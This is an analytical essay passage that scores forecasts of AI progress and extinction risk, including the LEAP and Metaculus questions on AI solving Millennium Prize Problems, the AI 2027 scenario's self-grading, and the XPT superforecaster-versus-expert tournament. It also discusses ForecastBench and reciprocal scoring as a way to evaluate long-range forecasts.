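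Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within about a year and a half. Many pessimists thought current AI could only recombine known techniques. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

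AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they can. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

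The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 both imply a 4% to 5% chance of a solution in any given year. The first solution came a week before the first year ended.

The timing also depended partly on corporate rivalry. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI took up Navier-Stokes only after hearing rumours that Anthropic was about to solve it. The work apparently took about a week, up to 10,000 AI agents at once and between $2 million and $22.5 million of computing. Hassabis had the right problem and was off by about two months, but he had the wrong company. Even a panelist who had studied AI's mathematical ability closely in 2025 would have had no way to foresee that week of work.

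The LEAP question is nevertheless still open, because the rules that Murphy and colleagues print require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution came from AI or from people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If people found it with AI's help, three of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

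The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful, writing in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but says the proof will be arduous for humans to understand and defends an unhurried evaluation.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that the Clay Institute treats a problem as solved only if a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the announcement of the prize. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40%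 for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Under the two-year rule, the earliest possible dates are September 2028 for Navier-Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann. Another seven-year wait would run past the 2030 deadline. The table shows how the 2030 forecasts would score either way (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2030 | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the lower quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
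| Median expert | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Median superforecaster | 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Expert at the upper quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A "yes" would favour the forecasters at 50% over those at 10% by a factor of five, a lot for a single question. The printed rules for the 2027 question don't mention the prize or the two-year wait, so the Forecasting Research Institute might settle it as "yes" if the Clay Institute clearly accepts either proof next year. Mayland, who had read the small print most closely, would then score 0.96, close to the worst possible.

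The panelists' written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Panelists who doubted that current AI could do this kind of mathematics were wrong, but those who gave low figures because the Clay Institute is slow may still be right. A forecast of 10% alone doesn't show which reason the forecaster had.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) used a stricter test, requiring that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Seventeen forecasters together gave that a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would probably not count as independent work, but the work of OpenAI's agents might.

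### AI 2027, marked by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario follows AI from 2025 until it automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland filled it with figures and dates so that people could check it.

AI Futures Project did the first check of its own AI 2027 scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the pace of progress relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction. If the scenario had something happening in six months and it took twelve, the pace is 50%. The overall pace was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

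| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. The best score had been 72%, and it rose by less than a fifth as much as predicted.

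The 65% depends on the graders' decision to average by category. They did so because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The result for METR's time horizons depends even more on the choice of baseline. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the group's model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The graders disclosed all this and published their spreadsheet, but people who grade their own forecast make many such decisions knowing which options would improve their score.

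Some of the successful predictions were also easy to make. The scenario described companies training a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour, which the graders admit companies were already doing when the scenario was written. A better prediction was that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations, prove unreliable in practice and still change how programmers work.

If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 become 32, so the events the scenario places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and run until mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it places those events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

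In the spring of 2026, new evidence led Kokotajlo to move his median date for the full automation of coding from 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer, he and his colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, up from 65%. Part of that rise reflects a change in what they counted, because they no longer included the old benchmark and computing predictions, among them the SWE-bench prediction that had missed.

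The scenario's 2026 chapters have had mixed results. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own, about a year earlier than AI does so in the scenario. The scenario also describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there is no public sign that this has happened.

### The essay that predicted AGI by 2027

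Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. That date is still a year away, but some of his other claims can already be checked.

He expected a huge increase in spending on chips and data centres, and companies have spent even more than he projected. His rough estimate of AI revenue was about $100 billion a year, but even the highest count in March 2026 was about $60 billion. He also expected open-source models to fade as companies kept their best methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best freely downloadable Chinese models were roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones.

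He was right about open models if he meant only that the very best models would stay closed. But much of his case for guarding AI companies like weapons laboratories assumed that secrecy would deny rivals the technology, and a lead of a few months only delays them. If his forecast is read that way, it was wrong, and the error damages his policy argument more than AGI arriving later than he predicted would.

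### Ten forecasts with odds attached

Planned Obsolescence published a better kind of list in January 2026, made up of five pairs of tasks. The forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She marked the forecasts on 13 August, with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
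|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player after 50 hours | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
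| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The paper is an ambiguous case because AI agents had found good enough results, but critics doubted the agents could explain them well enough to publish. The author counted it as achieved in spirit.

Her stated odds don't support her conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Assuming a steady rate, a task with an 80% chance of being done within eleven and a half months has about a 62% chance of being done within seven. For a task with a 20% chance, the seven-month chance is about 13%. So she should have expected about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones to be done by mid-August, and on a generous count, that many were.

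Her surprise probably came from uneven progress across the tasks, with mathematics advancing especially fast, and from a separate forecast about time horizons that already looked too low in March. It may also reflect her choice of tasks, since she notes that she picked ones that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

Because she stated odds, readers can at least ask whether she is well calibrated, but ten forecasts are too few to establish that she is. If the party and the video arrive by December, her forecasts for all five of the easier tasks will have come true. That would also be unsurprising for events with an 80% chance, since all five would happen about one time in three if they were independent.

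### A hit rate without odds

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a much longer record but gives no probabilities. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

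This doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident. Suppose they privately gave every prediction the same probability, and partial hits count as misses.

| Probability they had in mind | Share that came true | Average Brier score | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 0.33 | Far too cautious |
| 50% | 48% | 0.25 | Well calibrated |
| 90% | 48% | 0.43 | Far too confident |

All three rows have the same hits and misses. The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. That is fair, but it also means they could raise their hit rate next year by choosing safer events. They had two clear hits out of ten in the latest round, which could mean that they forecast badly or that they chose less likely events.

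The explanations are more useful than the total. Most misses got the direction right but the date too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, and this happened by 2022. They also sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as Hassabis did with Navier-Stokes.

An analysis of the predictions up to the 2024 edition scores them by subject, with half credit for partial hits. Predictions about industry scored 75%, research 63%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. The authors conclude that they are better at predicting what engineers will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. But predictions about policy scored 67%, higher than research, which complicates that conclusion. There were also only four predictions each on geopolitics and investment, so one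 more hit in either would have raised its score to at least 50%.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, so readers can't correct forecasts simply by moving every date earlier.

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have missed in different directions, depending on the forecasters and the year. Participants in the 2022 XPT underestimated scores, superforecasters most of all, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who followed AI closely in 2025 did better. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast of the 413 people who had entered the previous year's survey was about right on benchmarks overall. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. In 2026, forecasts were too low again. By May,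 METR's stricter time horizon had already reached the range that the LEAP panel forecast for the end of the year.

The *AI 2027* team seems inclined to overestimate progress on coding benchmarks in particular. Kokotajlo and two colleagues entered the 2025 survey under their own names and finished 41st, 16th and 10th out of 413. Each did worst on a test of software or AI research skills, where progress was slower than he had forecast. They did well on a test of hacking ability, where most other entrants had expected too little progress.

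AI revenue has mostly exceeded forecasts. Entrants in the 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the companies building AGI by about half, and OpenAI earned slightly more than the scenario predicted. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion forecast is the exception. He was forecasting two years ahead, so he may have been right about the direction but wrong about the date, like the *State of AI Report* in its forecast about chips.

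Forecasts of how society would react have erred the other way. The 2025 entrants expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did. The *AI 2027* group also considers this its worst error, though it now doubts that the poll it chose was a good measure of public attention. Spending on AI can grow quickly while most voters think about other things, so revenue is a poor guide to how society will react.

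Driverless cars will soon provide a good test of forecasts about adoption in the physical world. The median LEAP expert expected them to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland, who gave more weight to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city, forecast 2.2%. Waymo, the only company running such a service when LEAP asked the question, had about 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024.

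AI's effect on research is the hardest to score, because people disagree about how large it has been so far. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would nearly double the speed of research on AI software by the end of 2026. The graders marked this as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 4% and 20%. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. When asked in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had sped up their own coding about fourfold.

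Mathematics looks like the opposite case, since AI solved famous problems decades before the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it to. Even there, solving problems may not always advance the subject. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, complained in September that AI companies were publishing answers with little insight into how their models had found them, and rarely disclosed the failed attempts from which mathematicians often learn most. Forecasters who gave AI a high chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 were right, but nobody understands the proof yet, so mathematicians have not learned from it.

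## Whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range risk estimates to trust

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone now. People could instead give more weight to the views on extinction of forecasters who did best on questions that have already closed. That makes sense only if skill at forecasting two or three years ahead carries over to the distant future. One purpose of the XPT was to test this.

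### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger began planning the XPT in 2021. They had found individual authors' guesses about the main dangers to humanity, but no systematic survey of a large group. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger about the result. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. (Hadshar gives these two numbers the wrong way round.)

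Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

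Every participant in the tournament answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions in total. The Forecasting Research Institute later counted 172, probably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. A payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

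The table shows median estimates. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as in LEAP's question, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The experts estimating a particular danger are specialists in it.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
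| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

In the last row, the two groups agreed almost exactly on the danger from impacts, for which geologists and astronomers have a record of past events. They disagreed about dangers that have no such record. This counts against the idea that experts simply handle small probabilities badly.

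On AI, the experts and superforecasters also disagreed proportionally more about the near future than about the distant one. In Hadshar's figures, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). It was about 37 times as high for 2050 and about eight times as high for 2100.

Clancy asked whether faster science does more good than harm once the danger of engineered pandemics is included, and the answer depended heavily on which of the two groups' forecasts he used. Karger advises treating the conclusion as uncertain in such cases. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

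Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were a representative sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the dangers weren't real, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on those dangers to join. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

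### Four months of argument

In the private first round, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By October the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to attribute the change to persuasion. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because the participants had spent months arguing in teams, and the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety.

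Participants blamed the format for some of the failure. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one recalled waiting so long for replies, more than a week, that he had forgotten the question by the time they came. He had a dozen teammates, most of them with anonymous usernames. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

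Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He said he met nobody on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. He also said that many other superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

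More time and better conversation might not have helped much, though. The institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes, whose median estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%. Their estimates barely changed, even though they each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The pattern can't show which side was reasoning badly, because it fits both this explanation and a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous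 only once it is much more capable.

### The first scores

By mid-2025 the institute could settle 38 of the 172 questions. Some of the clearest misses were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (mathematics problems, general knowledge and understanding long texts), and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

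| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and they may also have underestimated spending. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and the median expert $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $63 million.

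Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

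In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may reflect real knowledge of AI, or just specialists' optimism about their field that happened to be right this time.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain that difference. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants.

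Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

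The success of the no-change rule is a reason for caution about using short-range accuracy to judge long-range risk estimates. Applied to extinction, the rule gives a probability of zero, because humanity has not gone extinct so far. It scored well on the 38 questions without using any information about AI, pathogens or nuclear war, and a cautious human forecaster could earn a good score in much the same way.

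### A correlation close to zero

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-range forecasters were about as divided over the risk of extinction as the worst, so these results give readers no reason to lean toward either low or high estimates.

Karger expected something like this before the scores came in. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their short-range forecasts were surprisingly similar. If two people both expect a benchmark score of 70, the actual score can't show which of them is right about extinction, and neither can more questions of the same kind.

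The study was also too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 38 questions at most, a participant's score depends partly on luck, which makes any real correlation look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here means how strongly people's scores on one set of questions correlate with their scores on a similar set. If reliability was 0.25 and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, the expected correlation in the study would be 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of about that size.

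The questions weren't independent either, because all four AI results in the table depended largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Four independent results would together favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65, but if these four amount to a single outcome, the factor is between two and four.

Another difficulty is that the participants were all fairly good short-range forecasters, so differences in skill can't explain much of their disagreement about long-range risk. Including the public widens the range of skill but doesn't reveal a pattern linking skill to risk estimates. The public forecast much worse than either group of participants, but members of the public who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI, which is between the two groups' medians.

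Finally, the accuracy score combined questions on largely unrelated subjects, so someone who understood AI well and hydrogen badly would get a middling score. A better test would compare accuracy on AI questions alone with views on AI risk, but too few AI questions have been settled, and those are too closely connected, for it to show much yet.

Choosing a different set of accurate forecasters can also change the answer. In the comments on the 2023 announcement, one reader noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and Peter Wildeford had all done very well in recent public contests, and that all three put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader warned that these were only three cases, noticed by someone who shared their concern.

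Even a strong correlation would have shown only what skilled short-range forecasters believe about 2100. Readers would still have had to assume that such people are better than others at forecasting that far ahead. The near-zero result establishes only that nobody can use these scores to argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more trust, since they forecast no better than the experts in this tournament.

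### Whether the AI misses discredit the low estimates

Some people think the four AI results matter more than the overall score. The superforecasters who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% also gave a 2.3% chance to an achievement that AI reached within three years. If they thought the danger was low because they doubted that AI would become powerful, evidence of rapid progress should make them more worried.

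A survey after the tournament allows an estimate of how much more. It asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast of extinction caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore raise their extinction estimate to about 1%, a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave AGI by 2047 about a 40% chance, on a somewhat different definition. Moving from 13% to 40% would raise the extinction estimate from 0.225% to about 0.5%, if nothing else changed. These calculations combine medians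 from different questions and partly different people, but they suggest that correcting the error about capability would roughly double the low estimate and leave most of the disagreement in place.

The superforecasters saw less reason to change their forecasts. The institute followed up with a few XPT participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts. Over about the same period, Metaculus's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%.

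The results could also mean that forecasting what AI will be able to do is a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people. A catastrophe also depends on whether companies and governments hand AI control of important systems, whether its goals conflict with human ones, whether regulators step in and how well people defend themselves. XPT participants who doubted extinction made arguments that benchmark scores can't test, such as that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

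The 22 people in the later project provide the best evidence for this reading. The worried group gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the sceptics gave 90%. The two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe still differed 250-fold. The institute also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. The best one it found could be expected to close about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

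Much of that disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population. If someone expects the danger to arrive after 2100, we could learn little about whether it is real from their forecasts of events before 2030, even if those forecasts were all correct.

The two skills are not entirely separate. According to McCluskey, the sceptics remembered that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted, and inferred that people who expect the most from a new technology are usually wrong. That rule of thumb supports doubts about both AI's capabilities and its effects on the world. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2% to 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year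 before 2100, compared with 25% for the AI experts. If the rule was wrong about capabilities, that is some reason to trust it less about effects.

The misses therefore justify raising the superforecasters' estimate somewhat. They give much less support to the experts' estimate of 3%, because the experts also underestimated AI and have no better record on catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's author had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, well above either group. He felt some obligation to defer to the tournament and lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, but after reading McCluskey's account of the arguments, he could not go lower.

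### What 2030 will add

The next large batch of XPT questions closes in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to check whether the people who did well by 2025 also did well by 2030. This will be the tournament's first direct evidence on whether skill carries over from one range to another, although the step from three years to eight is small compared with the step to 78 years, the range of the forecasts for 2100.

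Among the AI questions, the groups differ most clearly on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't. The question can therefore provide strong evidence only against the superforecasters.

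Other questions cover employment in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer to the disagreement than benchmark scores are, because they concern AI's effect on the economy. More results will also come in on hydrogen, carbon capture, global temperature, and public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030. These non-AI results should show whether the experts' tendency to expect faster change makes their forecasts more accurate in general or only on AI.

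The forecasts of catastrophe itself will remain almost untested. Experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.01%, so if none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.003.

### AI forecasters have the same problem

The institute also tracks AI systems' forecasting on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement.

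In early July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander announced that AI superforecasters had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a more cautious claim. A system from the company Cassi AI led the main ranking and placed above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, but the institute could not statistically distinguish it, or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from superforecasters overall.

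Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. If the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 15% of the time, so there could easily be a real gap. For Cassi's system the figure was 41%, which makes parity more believable. The human data was also out of date. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer ones. It planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn of 2026. Until humans and machines answer the same questions, it is reasonable to conclude parity from the evidence, but not superiority.

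The result of that contest is weaker evidence about whose extinction forecasts to trust than it may seem. A system can join the main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so its record can rest on questions that closed within weeks. Participants in the XPT forecast up to three years ahead, and their scores still did not show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. Matching superforecasters over 50 days gives even less reason to trust an AI system's forecasts for the end of the century.

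AI systems can answer thousands of questions in a day, so luck would distort their scores far less than it distorted scores in the XPT, which rested on 38 questions at most. But more short-range questions can't make up for the lack of long-range ones. Agreement among several AI systems would also be weak evidence, because they have learned from much of the same writing, including the published estimates of extinction risk they would be checking.

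## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

To score long-range forecasts without the outcome, researchers have tried using other people's forecasts, unreliable stand-ins for the outcome, early events that bear on it, and money.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another. An organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other, and asks everyone to predict the other team's median forecast. The penalty is

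(f − m)²,

where f is the person's forecast and m is the other team's median. The organiser can work this out as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100.

Forecasters should score best by reporting what they believe, because they don't know what the other team will say. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and unbiased will expect its forecast to be near the truth, so their best guess about that forecast is also their best guess about the world. Karger and colleagues show this in a model in which each forecaster gets one noisy but unbiased hint about the right answer. A larger prize for being close to the other team's forecast also gives forecasters more reason to work for a better hint.

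The model assumes that forecasters share no opinion before they get their hints. Suppose instead that everyone starts by thinking a risk is 3%, and one forecaster finds evidence that convinces her it is 20%. If she doubts that the other team has seen the evidence, she should enter something close to 3%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But the finder still has to persuade about half the team before the median moves much.

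Teams could also agree on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so they could settle on any of these numbers. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her answer. This is one reason to recruit people with good records. Organisers can also keep team membership secret so that friends can't agree on answers.

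In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, which the researchers called Brier scoring. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so more negative is better.

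| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored on accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on best guesses, and both clearly beat the lottery. Brier scoring did better on the second measure, which adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each of the five percentiles a person gave. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But the second measure penalises people for admitting uncertainty, so the first is the fairer test.

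The experiment was easier than a forecast of extinction in one important way, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing to match real outcomes. People in the reciprocal group so had good reason to think that the panel would be close to the truth. When two teams forecast extinction, neither team is competing to match a real outcome.

### Two teams can be wrong together

The researchers then used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill, and how many it would kill under each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They ranked a bundle of masks and a three-week stay-at-home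 order first, estimating that it would save more than 40,000 lives, and a $20 billion vaccine prize last.

Later research supported some of this ranking. For example, it found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. It found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states tried.

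Forecasters also seem to have been mostly honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average.

The forecasts of total deaths did worse. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000 deaths. For 2021, the pooled median was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost three times as many deaths by the end of September. A forecast of 379,000 deaths for 2020 would have been right but received a poor score, assuming that the other team's median was near the pooled one. Agreement between teams shows that they reason alike from the same information, but it can't reveal an error that both make.

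In their later proposal for forecasting existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggested "shadowing", which pairs every long-range question with a question about what other people will answer. Forecasters would then get feedback within days. Karger and colleagues advised trusting the resulting scores only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict outcomes that someone can check.

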